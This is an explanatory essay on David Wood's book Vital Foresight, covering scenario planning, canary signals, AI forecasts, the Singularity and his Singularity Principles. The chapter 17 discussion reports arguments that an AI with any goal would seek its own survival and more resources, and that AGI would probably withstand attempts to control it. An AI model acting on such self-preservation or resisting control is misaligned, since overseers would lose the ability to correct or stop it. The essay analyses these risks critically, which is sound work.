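# David Wood's Vital Foresight (2021) and its treatment of AI and existential risk

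## The book and its case for better foresight

*Vital Foresight: The Case for Active Transhumanism* (2021) is a 642-page book by the British futurist David Wood. It discusses how fast-moving technology could help or harm civilisation, and how people can foresee these effects early enough to act. Wood began writing in August 2020 and published the ebook on 23 June 2021 and the paperback on 3 July.

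Wood came to foresight from industry. He worked in mobile computing and smartphones for 25 years, at first mostly as a software engineer on the system that became Symbian OS. By 2004 he was executive vice president for research, and his job was to watch for disruptions that could destroy or boost the business. He chairs London Futurists and has organised hundreds of public meetings for it. The group lists him as author or lead editor of twelve books.

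Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use reason and technology to go beyond present human limits. Wood calls his own version active transhumanism and builds it on thirteen values. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Wood uses "the Singularity" to mean the emergence of AGI and the transformation of human life that follows.

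Wood's thesis, stated in the preface, is that coming waves of technological change will bring either global destruction or "sustainable superabundance", his name for lasting plenty for everyone. He argues that the outcome depends on whether transhumanist ideas gain ground soon enough in politics, education and people's vision of the future.

The book has 17 chapters. Eight deal with foresight, two with technology, two with transhumanism and its critics, and three with politics, geopolitics and education. Chapter 16 returns to the dangers from chapter 4, and chapter 17 is about the Singularity. Friends had told Wood to keep the "toxic" word transhumanism off the cover. He kept it there but held back the full treatment until chapter 11. In *Follow-ups from the future of Transhumanist Studies*, a 2021 post on his blog dw2, he explained that he wanted readers to meet transhumanism as the answer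 to real dangers, not as an otherworldly idea with no problem to solve. The order also helps sceptical readers, who can try the foresight method and judge it without accepting transhumanism.

### Several futures instead of one forecast

Wood begins with South Africa between Nelson Mandela's release from prison in February 1990 and the first all-race elections in April 1994, when nobody knew how the crisis would end. In September 1991 the economist Pieter le Roux gathered a team of 22 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch, with Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator. The team included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the African National Congress (ANC), an economist from the rival Pan African Congress, trade unionists, academics, company executives and a manager from the Chamber of Mines.

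The Mont Fleur team met for three workshops of three days each. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), a reprint of the team's report with an introduction by Kahane, describes their method. The team wrote 30 stories about the coming decade, then cut them to nine and finally to four. They kept stories that were plausible and internally consistent, whether or not anyone liked them, and rejected one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa because it failed that test. Because telling a story commits nobody to anything, an ANC member could propose one about economic growth through repression, which would have had no place in a normal party debate.

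The four that remained were:

- *Ostrich*: the parties reach no settlement, and an unrepresentative government carries on.
- *Lame Duck*: they reach one, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- *Icarus*: a popular new government spends heavily, the economy booms for a year or two, and then it crashes and hurts the people the spending was meant to help.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: the government keeps to sustainable policies, growth starts slowly and averages nearly five percent a year, and most groups share in it.

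The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups. F. W. de Klerk, who led the governing National Party, responded, "I am not an Ostrich." Kahane credits the exercise with giving people a common vocabulary, building informal ties across the political spectrum, and making at least one party rethink its approach to the constitutional talks. The *Icarus* warning carried weight because some of the left's leading economists had helped write it. The new government's fiscal caution after 1994 came as a surprise. According to Daily Maverick, *Flamingos* predicted with some accuracy the prudence and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years.

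"Foreseen" may be the wrong word, because some of the people who wrote the scenario later had the power to bring it about. Manuel became finance minister, and Mboweni ran the central bank. For Wood's purposes that is arguably better than a correct prediction, since he wants foresight to change what people do, but it also makes the effect of the exercise very hard to isolate. Kahane, who had good reason to praise the project, writes that it did not resolve the crisis, that its ideas were not new, and that dozens of other forums were meeting at the time. He also regrets that the team left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter.

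Wood returns to scenarios in chapter 8 with Destino Colombia, a similar exercise from the late 1990s. His sources include a prologue by Juan Manuel Santos, the Colombian president who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2016. If the exercise helped bring peace, it took most of two decades to do so.

### Forecasts that seemed bad

Chapter 3 revisits well-known forecasts of famine, plague, ice ages, artificial intelligence, war and terrorism. Wood (2021), in *Twenty key themes in Vital Foresight*, calls these examples of "seemingly bad" foresight. He also argues that many attempts at prediction make the future worse.

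For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that there would be mass starvation in the 1970s. Six years later the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "Lifeboat Ethics", an argument against helping the poor. In Transpolitica's *Endnotes for Vital Foresight*, Wood then lists sources on the Green Revolution, when plant breeders used dwarfing genes from Japan to produce short, high-yielding wheat. Ehrlich had projected population growth but assumed that farming technology would stay roughly the same.

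Wood also notes that later editions of Ehrlich's book changed "in the 1970s" to "in the 1970s and 1980s". If an author can move a forecast's date, readers can never fully establish that it was wrong or learn from the mistake. Wood does cite the defence that Ehrlich and his wife Anne published in 2009.

The lesson from swine flu is nearly the opposite, that people who believe the last alarm was false find the next one easier to dismiss. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in 2009, and a year later *Der Spiegel* was looking back on a "panic". Wood's endnotes follow this with a March 2020 column headlined "We Go From Hysteria to Hysteria", and then with Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic rehearsal whose warnings the government had buried. Forecasters can therefore do harm by predicting disaster too readily, as can the public by remembering only that the disaster didn't happen.

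### Eleven landmines, and the habits that hide them

Wood describes eleven "landmines", dangers that could extensively damage civilisation. His headings are terse, but the cases in his endnotes clarify them.

| Landmine | Cases among Wood's sources |
|---|---|
| The "left behinds" | Inequality, insecure work, "deaths of despair" |
| WMD proliferation | Nuclear near-misses, the sarin attack in Tokyo |
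| Biotech hazards | Pathogens that escaped from laboratories |
| Infotech hazards | Cyberattacks and leaks of personal data |
| Financial instabilities | Hyperinflation, the crashes of 1929 and 2008 |
| Environmental instabilities | Ozone loss, microplastics, climate tipping points |
| Democracy under threat | Mass killing under dictators, falling satisfaction with democracy |
| Cancers within society | Market failures, the military-industrial complex |
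| Reason under threat | Conspiracy theories, false news |
| Divided nations | Cold War conflicts, rivalry over AI and autonomous weapons |
| Divided aging | The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor, costly medicines |

Wood treats AI as part of other landmines, such as the rivalry between nations, rather than as a landmine of its own. He also writes of "meta-landmines", presumably dangers that weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. For example, a country that can no longer judge evidence well will handle a pandemic badly, however capable its laboratories are. A drawback of such a broad list is that the word "landmine" covers dangers of very different severity. An engineered pathogen might kill a large part of humanity, while financial crashes, though terrible, have so far not destroyed civilisation.

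Wood argues that people walk into dangers this large because of "shortsight". He says evolution fitted human minds to a slower and more local world, leaving them with eight weaknesses in judging the future. In his chapter headings, he names what misleads people: exponentials, probabilities, confidence, normalcy, efficiency, immediacy, sovereignty and loyalty.

Some of these are familiar from psychology. Under confidence, Wood cites Ola Svenson's 1981 study of whether drivers think they are more skilful than other drivers. Immediacy covers procrastination. Others concern whole societies. Efficiency, to judge by his sources, is about systems with no slack, such as farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to the same disease. Sovereignty is about states that guard their independence when the danger crosses borders. Loyalty covers the falsehoods that people accept because they help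 their own side. Wood also cites a book there on red teaming, the practice of paying someone to attack your plan before an enemy does.

Exponential growth is easy to underestimate, as an invented example (not from Wood's book) shows. A quantity starts at 1% of a dangerous limit and doubles every year, so after *t* years it stands at 2^*t* percent. It reaches 8% after three years, 64% after six and 128% after seven. An observer who drew a straight line through the first three years would see a rise of about 2.3 points a year and conclude that the limit was still nearly 40 years away. More than half of the rise to the limit happens in the last year before it is reached, and there is little to see for most of the period when action would be easy.

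Wood draws here on Moore's law, on the number of transistors on a chip, and Cooper's law, a similar rule for wireless communication. But he does not assume that every steep curve will continue. Another of his twenty themes is that most advice about disruption and exponentials gets something badly wrong, and one of his section headings is "Accumulating treacle". Real curves can flatten, so the observer at 8% needs a way to find out whether this one will.

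### Canary signals and plans for surprise

A canary signal is an early sign, chosen in advance, that a danger is growing. The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground because carbon monoxide distressed the birds before the miners noticed anything. Wood (2023) explains the idea briefly in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, published two years after the book. The piece starts from a stand-off in which one side sees a grave risk and the other sees a minor problem. Neither can prove its case yet, but they may be able to agree on what event would settle it and what would then need urgent action.

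Choosing a signal also makes a person's view falsifiable, because they commit to reconsidering it if something they don't expect happens. If Ehrlich had named a harvest figure in 1968 that would change his mind, he would have found it much harder to move the date of his prediction. Wood intends this commitment to apply to both optimists and pessimists. He planned a companion question about which signs should lead people to *lower* their estimates of the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

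Good warning signs are hard to find. When Wood asked about them for AI in a survey, one participant answered that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, had once seemed a good canary, or early warning sign, but no longer did. Another expected any disaster to follow wide adoption and many small changes, with no single event that could serve as a warning. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more systematic method, in which a range of experts work together to draw causal graphs, maps of which developments lead to which others, and use them to identify early warning signs. Wood instead uses the eleven landmines as examples. His approach is easier for a general reader to copy, but it depends more on the judgement of whoever picks the sign.

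The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what a signal should prompt. WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files for ransom, spread by itself to as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries. British hospitals lost access to patients' records and cancelled appointments. The narrator of *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a fictional history of failed AI governance that draws on real events, traces the attack to the Lazarus group in North Korea. Lazarus had built the software partly from an attack tool that another group stole from the US National Security Agency. It then behaved in ways its makers did not expect and earned them little.

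The narrator calls WannaCry a canary signal that politicians ignored. Wood (2024) had made the same point a few months earlier in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*. Besides repairing the hospitals' computers, leaders should have asked what larger disaster a similar group could cause with more powerful AI that it understood just as poorly and lost control of in the same way.

Specialists had already raised the alarm. Dave (2017), in *They predicted the 'WannaCry' ransomware cyberattack, so how come few listened?*, reported that about a month before the attack, the security firm Alert Logic had dropped nearly all its other projects to study the leaked tools, with dozens of engineers working in shifts for 36 hours. The publication of a government's hacking tools was a usable warning sign, but nobody had arranged who must act on such a sign, or how fast.

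Wood defines a canary signal as one that people choose beforehand, but he gave WannaCry the label years afterwards. Almost any past event can look like a warning once someone knows what to look for. The example is good evidence that institutions dismiss warnings, but much weaker evidence that they could have identified this one in advance.

No set of signals will cover everything, so Wood adds "surprise anticipation", seven principles for handling the contingencies of any large project. The accompanying cases in chapter 7 are well chosen. The Apollo programme met its deadline after NASA adopted a route to the Moon that it had nearly passed over, and Wood also cites the speech William Safire drafted for President Nixon in case the astronauts could not come home. The war on cancer that Nixon launched in 1971 and the long effort to build a fusion reactor also had clear goals and large budgets,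 but both fell far behind early hopes.

Signals and contingency plans also need people who will change their minds. Wood's example is the clergyman Henry Whitehead, who doubted John Snow's theory that a water pump in Broad Street had spread cholera in London in 1854. Whitehead went door to door to test the theory and found the probable first case himself.

### If forecasters are so often wrong

In the preface, Wood raises the objection that forecasting has too poor a record to be trusted, and he concedes most of it. He writes that forecasts of doom and of plenty seem to have been wrong at least as often as right. Worse, he says, they have narrowed people's view, encouraged fatalism and drawn attention away from the risks that mattered. He puts futurism's public reputation barely above that of tabloid horoscopes.

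Wood's own industry illustrates his case for better foresight. In 2001 he wrote an article titled "Towards the 100 millionth Symbian OS phone", and Symbian announced that milestone in 2006. A year later its chief executive dismissed Google's Android as just another Linux platform. By 2012 Android had passed 500 million activations, and Wood's later history of Symbian has the word "fall" in its subtitle. Symbian had foreseen the growth of smartphones but misjudged the rival that would take the market, even though Wood's job there had included watching for disruptions. To his credit, he lists the evidence for all of this in his endnotes.

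Wood bases part of his defence on the Mont Fleur method, which does not rely on a single prediction, and part on the research of Philip Tetlock. Tetlock co-leads the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year forecasting study, according to Farnam Street's *Philip Tetlock*. Volunteers in the project gave probabilities for questions that would have a definite answer by a fixed date, and the researchers scored their forecasts. Some people, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, consistently did better than the rest. They tended to be comfortable with numbers and quick to revise their views given new information. Forecasting is therefore a skill that varies between people and can be improved.

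Tetlock's research supports Wood's advice on how to think more than it supports his conclusion. Most of Tetlock's questions closed within about a year, but Wood's thesis concerns decades, and nobody can score "destruction or superabundance" that soon. Canary signals can partly address this problem by breaking a long-range claim into nearer events that people can check.

Tetlock's work also poses a problem for Wood. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin divided thinkers into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Tetlock's earlier research found that foxes made better forecasters, and Wood is a hedgehog by this definition. He addresses the problem in chapter 8, in a section titled "Hedgehogs, good, bad, and vital", and places his 33-word thesis in the middle of it. In Wood's summary, a single-minded vision of the future is both important and dangerous. He has some support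 from the business writer Jim Collins, who found that outstanding companies organise themselves around one simple idea. A single vision also fits the aim Wood sets in the preface, to get people past the paralysis of "future shock" and working together on practical projects, since a fox who sees many possibilities may never choose a direction.

This is a persuasive case for having a shared goal. But Wood's sentence is also a forecast, since it allows for only two outcomes. The Mont Fleur team thought muddling through was dangerous, yet they kept a scenario for it, *Lame Duck*, and Wood's sentence has no equivalent. He could reply that humanity cannot muddle through forever with technologies this powerful. That may be true, but it is also a prediction, and by his own rule he should give it a canary signal, a development named in advance that would lead him to abandon it.

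## What the book says about AI, the Singularity and catastrophic risk

Wood deals with AI mainly in three chapters. Chapter 3 covers old forecasts about AI that seem to have failed, chapter 10 discusses AI's likely progress in the 2020s, and chapter 17 considers the chance that AI will end human control of the future. Chapter 3 is a little at odds with the other two, because decades of such forecasts give readers good reason to distrust new ones.

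### Seventy years of AI predictions

Wood's endnotes for chapter 3, on the Transpolitica site, begin with Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would have at least a 30% chance of passing for human in a five-minute typed conversation. In August 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected ten scientists to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months.

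Herbert Simon and Allen Newell went further in 1958, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics took seriously. Wood mentions Simon's Nobel Prize and Newell's Turing Award, so he almost certainly doesn't mean to present them as cranks. But IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, 29 years after their deadline. A computer arguably did not prove an important new theorem until May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

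Experts made the opposite mistake with the board game Go. In a 2014 *Wired* article that Wood cites, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The next year, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs.

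Wood probably calls such forecasts only "seemingly" bad because Simon and Newell were right about what computers would do but wrong about when. He drew the lesson openly in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, a chapter of his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*. He warns there against insisting either that AGI cannot arrive before a given date, such as 2030, or that it must have arrived by some later one.

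Wood argues that we can't count the human abilities AI still lacks and work out when it will have them all, because we don't know beforehand how many a new idea will supply. Suppose AI lacks seven abilities, and researchers have a good idea for supplying one of them. The idea may fall short because the ability is harder than it looked, it may supply only that ability, or it may supply several at once because the abilities were never really separate.

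### Fifteen changes before AGI

Chapter 10 is about NBIC (nanotech, biotech, infotech and cognotech), four fields that Wood expects to reinforce one another. AI comes under infotech. In his summary of the book, Wood mentions fifteen ways AI could change substantially in five to ten years, before it reaches AGI. The closest published list is in the 2022 chapter. The two lists are probably much the same, since most of the sources for items 4 to 14 in Transpolitica's *Endnotes for The Singularity Principles* also appear, in nearly the same order, in the 2021 book's endnotes.

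Grouped by subject, the fifteen are:

- *Training*: artificial training data, data that another AI has cleaned, and transfer learning, in which a system reuses what it learned on one task for another.
- *Methods*: systems that learn language from huge amounts of text; generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them; algorithms that evolve by mutation and selection; and algorithms that can tell causes from correlations.
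- *Brains and hardware*: ideas from neuroscience, "neuromorphic" chips that imitate brains, and quantum computers.
- *Feeling*: software that responds to human emotion, and software that has sensations of its own.
- *Design*: networks of AI modules with no central control, provably safe AI, and combinations of everything above.

Counting from 2021, Wood's window for the developments on his list runs from 2026 to 2031, so it has only just opened. His most accurate forecast was about language. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3 had no genuine understanding, but he expected its successors to show more apparent common sense. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The best models scored under 10% when the test came out in January 2025.

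GANs did less well. In May 2021, a month before *Vital Foresight* came out, two OpenAI researchers showed that diffusion, another technique, could produce better images, and it soon took over. Quantum computers have not driven AI forward either, though AI has helped quantum computing. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its models had found for certain problems in cryptography. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) describes the algorithm.

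Brain-like efficiency is also a long way off. Wood puts a human brain's power at about 10 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists the largest AI data centre as having about 946 megawatts of power for computing, enough for some 95 million brains. Provably safe AI, perhaps the item that matters most for his later argument, has not arrived. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

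Much of the recent progress came from making deep neural networks larger and training them better. Wood did not give this its own number in his list of approaches, and mentioned it only under combinations, as a "straightforward" addition. He correctly counts 120 pairs among sixteen approaches, but there are 560 groups of three, not "over five thousand". We can learn little even from the correct count because, as he admits, many combinations may add nothing.

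### What a singularity is, and why 2045

Chapter 17 turns from AI's gradual improvement to a possible break in history. Wood's sources include a 1950s conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann told Stanislaw Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a "singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as before.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by shooting off to infinity. Wood used a formula containing the year 2045 and explained in an endnote that he chose this constant as a nod to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The endnote gives the constant but not the formula. The simplest function that fits is 1/(2045 − *t*), where *t* is the year:

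| Year | Years left | 1/(2045 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2040 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2044 | 1 | 1 |
| 2044.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2044.99 | 0.01 | 100 |

The formula has no value in 2045 because it would require division by zero. Before then, the value doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An exponential curve, by contrast, takes the same time for every doubling and is finite at every date. Since nothing in the real world can become infinite, a singularity in a model is a sign that the model has stopped working and can't be used to predict what happens next.

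Wood pairs this idea with one from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1873 used "singular points" to describe situations where a tiny cause decides a huge outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside. Wood uses both ideas in his definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, another chapter of the 2022 book. He defines the Singularity as a radical break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts at most about a decade, and has practically unforeseeable results.

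Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the Singularity largely by extrapolating trends in computer hardware. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. People already spent at least $10¹¹ a year on computation, which at that price would add at least 10²⁵ computations per second each year. He then guessed how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

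Wood likes this argument for getting attention but not for forecasting. He objects that transistors are shrinking more slowly and that software does not improve along a smooth curve. He adds that a single discovery can lead to many advances at once, as deep learning did around 2012, and that progress depends on a stable society. In 2022 he thought it was credible that AGI would arrive by 2030, but more credible that it would arrive before 2050.

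Forecast dates for advanced AI have since moved much closer. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave what he calls "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance, provisionally 65%, of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

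These dates and 2045 refer to different events. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029. He keeps the word Singularity for 2045, when he expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. Wood counts the arrival of AGI as the start of the Singularity, so by his own definition he should have used Kurzweil's 2029 date, which is close to the forecasts of 2026.

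### Why superintelligence might be a catastrophe

Wood calls himself a singularitarian, someone who thinks the Singularity is a real prospect and that people should work to make it a good one. He sees no barrier to AGI in the nature of the mind. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he points to AI that composes music and makes art in reply to critics who thought machines could never match human creativity or intuition. Superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in all fields of reasoning, might follow quickly after AGI.

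In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's loop could exist without causing an explosion, depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a system's ability *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x*ᵖ. If *p* is greater than 1, ability approaches infinity at a fixed date, as in the 2045 formula. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *p* is smaller, growth is slower than exponential.

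Part of the loop now exists. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But nobody knows *p*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

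A very capable AI would be dangerous only if it served the wrong ends. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, because the machine may act too fast for them to step in. Wood also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" thought experiment. An AI with the single goal of making paperclips might, without hating anyone, turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including what people need to live.

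In later notes on his blog under the heading *singularity principles*, Wood argues that an AI "with any goal at all" will come to seek its own survival and more resources. A machine that is switched off can't make paperclips, and more resources help with nearly any task. In his view, self-preservation follows from logic alone, contrary to some people's hope that a machine without animal instincts would not care whether it survived.

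That claim is too strong, because a program with a small task and a deadline gains little from seizing resources. The argument applies much better to a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time, which is the sort of agent companies are trying to build.

The computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, two more of Wood's sources, disagree about how much people can do to control AI. Yampolskiy doubts that people could reliably contain a superintelligence. Russell blames the habit of giving machines fixed objectives, and proposes machines that are unsure what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. Wood's own position in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* is closer to Yampolskiy's. He writes that AGI might emerge with values that conflict with human flourishing, and would probably withstand attempts to control it.

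### The singularity shadow

Wood blames the "singularity shadow" for the fact that so many people laugh at the idea of such a serious danger. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he describes this shadow as a set of distortions that stop people seeing the real risks and opportunities. Enthusiasts cause much of the trouble. Some give a firm date for the Singularity based on a hardware trend, and some assume that the outcome will be glorious. Singularity University, an organisation that runs courses on technology, uses "singularity" for ordinary business disruption, such as digital cameras replacing film. Others wait for a machine to "become self-aware", although a very capable AI could be dangerous without having any feelings.

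Wood puts "unsound criticisms" in a separate section. His endnotes suggest that one example comes from *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple one-layer neural networks could not do certain elementary tasks. Many people thought this applied to all neural networks, but networks with more layers can do those tasks. Critics who point to the brain's low energy use make a similar mistake, because an inefficient machine can still be very capable.

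These replies are fair, but they mostly answer people who say AGI is impossible. They don't address the better objection that AI research may get harder as fast as AI gets smarter.

### Colliders, aliens and simulations

Chapter 17 also covers a singularity other than AGI. Under "A physics singularity", Wood's sources concern the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Opponents sued to stop the collider in 2008, and a US court dismissed the case in 2010. Physicists rebutted this fear by pointing out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

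"Shouting into the cosmos" is about sending messages to aliens, who might be hostile. Wood cites a statement by scientists and others who want a worldwide discussion before anyone transmits.

"Terminating the simulation" starts from Bostrom's 2003 argument that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, nearly all that could run such simulations choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. In the last case, whoever runs the simulation could turn it off. Wood also lists critics, including the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who calls the simulation hypothesis pseudoscience.

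The collider is the most useful comparison with AI. Similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, so physicists could check their theory against stars that still exist. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so someone who was right to ignore the collider scare can't dismiss AI risk on the same grounds.

In chapter 16, Wood discusses a more general danger, drawn from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, the few who did not would be enough to destroy civilisation.

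Bostrom concludes that a civilisation that keeps inventing will probably develop such a technology, and will need far stronger policing and global governance to survive it. Those powers could also support a tyranny. Wood seems aware of this, because his next two endnotes refer to British bodies that oversee the intelligence services.

### Did nuclear winter change Gorbachev's mind?

Warnings of catastrophe are only useful if people in power act on them. Wood's main evidence that they can do so is in the chapter 14 section "Contemplating extinction". He first discusses the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer", and then nuclear winter.

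In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks showed that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could darken the sky. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a large war could cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with Ronald Reagan that eliminated a whole class of missiles. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

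That is real evidence, but it is a politician's account of his own motives many years later. Wood's endnotes for earlier parts of the chapter give several other explanations: the war in Afghanistan, the human rights commitments in the Helsinki accords, and the spread of Western ideas among Soviet intellectuals. The timing is also a problem, because scientists had published the warnings by the end of 1983, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, yet the Soviet arsenal kept growing until about 1986. The threat of extinction seems to have helped a leader who already wanted a way out of the arms race. This is a weaker claim than saying that contemplating extinction changes policy.

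Nuclear winter was also an easier warning to act on than AI risk. It implied that even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker, so neither side gave up an advantage by holding back. Companies and governments that build advanced AI expect to gain a great deal from being first.

### How much weight AI gets

*Vital Foresight* ends with superintelligence but has surprisingly little about it among the eleven landmines, none of which is AI itself. The closest landmine is "Infotech hazards", and all eleven of its endnotes in chapter 4 concern computer security. When Wood returns to infotech hazards in chapter 16, his sources are again about cyberweapons and insecure devices.

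Even in chapter 17, Wood uses eight endnotes to source the argument from Good to Russell and 28 for colliders, aliens and simulations. Endnote counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since some subjects need more references than others. Wood calls the chapter the culmination of the book, and he may have left AGI out of the earlier list because he was saving it for the end.

The choice still has a cost, because the danger he ends with is not among the book's worked examples of canary signals.

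## The 21 Singularity Principles and how to apply them

To address the dangers in his last chapter, Wood proposes 21 recommendations, the Singularity Principles, for developing any powerful technology. They cover the NBIC fields now and AGI later. A month before *Vital Foresight* came out, Wood described them as a basis for practical policy, so they should be judged by whether a developer or regulator could act on them.

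### From a last chapter to a separate book

In the preface to *The Singularity Principles* (2022), on the Transpolitica site, Wood says he introduced the principles in 2021 with the same name and general format. In *Vital Foresight* they came after sixteen other chapters, and he came to think they needed a short book of their own. He was also dissatisfied with the many new books about AI, whose authors, in his view, either underestimated the threats and opportunities or proposed inadequate remedies. In *Pre-publication review* (June 2022), Wood put the new book at a little over 50,000 words, or about 260 pages, and planned to release it in July.

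The 2021 and 2022 versions both have 21 principles. Wood writes that he updated the content after recent debates, but he doesn't list the changes. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* mentions only that some descriptions evolved after he recorded an earlier video. The wording below is from 2022 and may differ in places from the 2021 chapter.

Wood also summarizes the principles by saying that people developing a technology should know what they want to achieve, which products and methods would serve that goal best, and how they will handle surprises.

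### Analysing goals and outcomes

Big projects are hard to stop. People feel committed, think they are in a race, or worry about their pay and careers. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood therefore gives developers six things to do before a project starts and to repeat while it runs:

- *Question desirability*: write down the outcomes you want, and consider several ways of getting them. Someone who wants less extreme weather should not fix on geoengineering straight away.
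- *Clarify externalities*: count the effects on outsiders, such as pollution, as part of the costs and benefits.
- *Require peer reviews*: bring in analysts who have no ties to the project team.
- *Involve multiple perspectives*: include lawyers and economists as well as engineers. They need not have a veto, but the team must take proper account of their concerns.
- *Analyse the whole system*: ask what else might change at the same time. A new AI may have to work alongside hostile AIs that don't exist yet.
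- *Anticipate fat tails*: plan for extreme outcomes that past data make look almost impossible.

A distribution has fat tails if extreme results occur far more often than a bell curve predicts. On a bell curve, only about three results in a thousand are more than three standard deviations from the average. With one measurement a day, a result more than six standard deviations away would occur less than once in a million years. But in August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A bell curve predicts one such day in roughly 10¹³⁵ years, so it was clearly the wrong model.

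Bell curves come from adding up many independent influences, and fat tails can appear when the influences are connected. Suppose a bank has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one year is about one in ten million. If instead nine years in ten are good, with a default rate of 3%, and one is bad, with a rate of 23%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of 20 or more defaults is about 8%. A bank that had seen only good years would have no sign of this risk in its data.

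Wood concludes that developers should avoid monocultures, in which everything can go wrong at once, and look for hidden connections. They should also ask whether they could survive total ruin, not just serious harm. The advice about monocultures applies directly to AI, since organisations that rely on the same model share its faults.

### Features of a good technology

The next six principles, in Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics*, are about the product itself:

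- *Reject opacity*: be wary of systems whose workings nobody understands.
- *Promote resilience*: build systems that correct their errors. James Watt's governor did this by reducing the pressure when a steam engine ran too fast.
- *Promote verifiability*: show in advance that the specification meets the real requirements and that the product meets the specification.
- *Promote auditability*: monitor the product in use, with prompt alarms, and reject any system that nobody can monitor.
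- *Clarify risks to users*: disclose biased data, weak algorithms and security holes, including to developers who build on the product.
- *Clarify trade-offs*: tell users where the design favours one ideal over another, such as one definition of fairness over a rival one.

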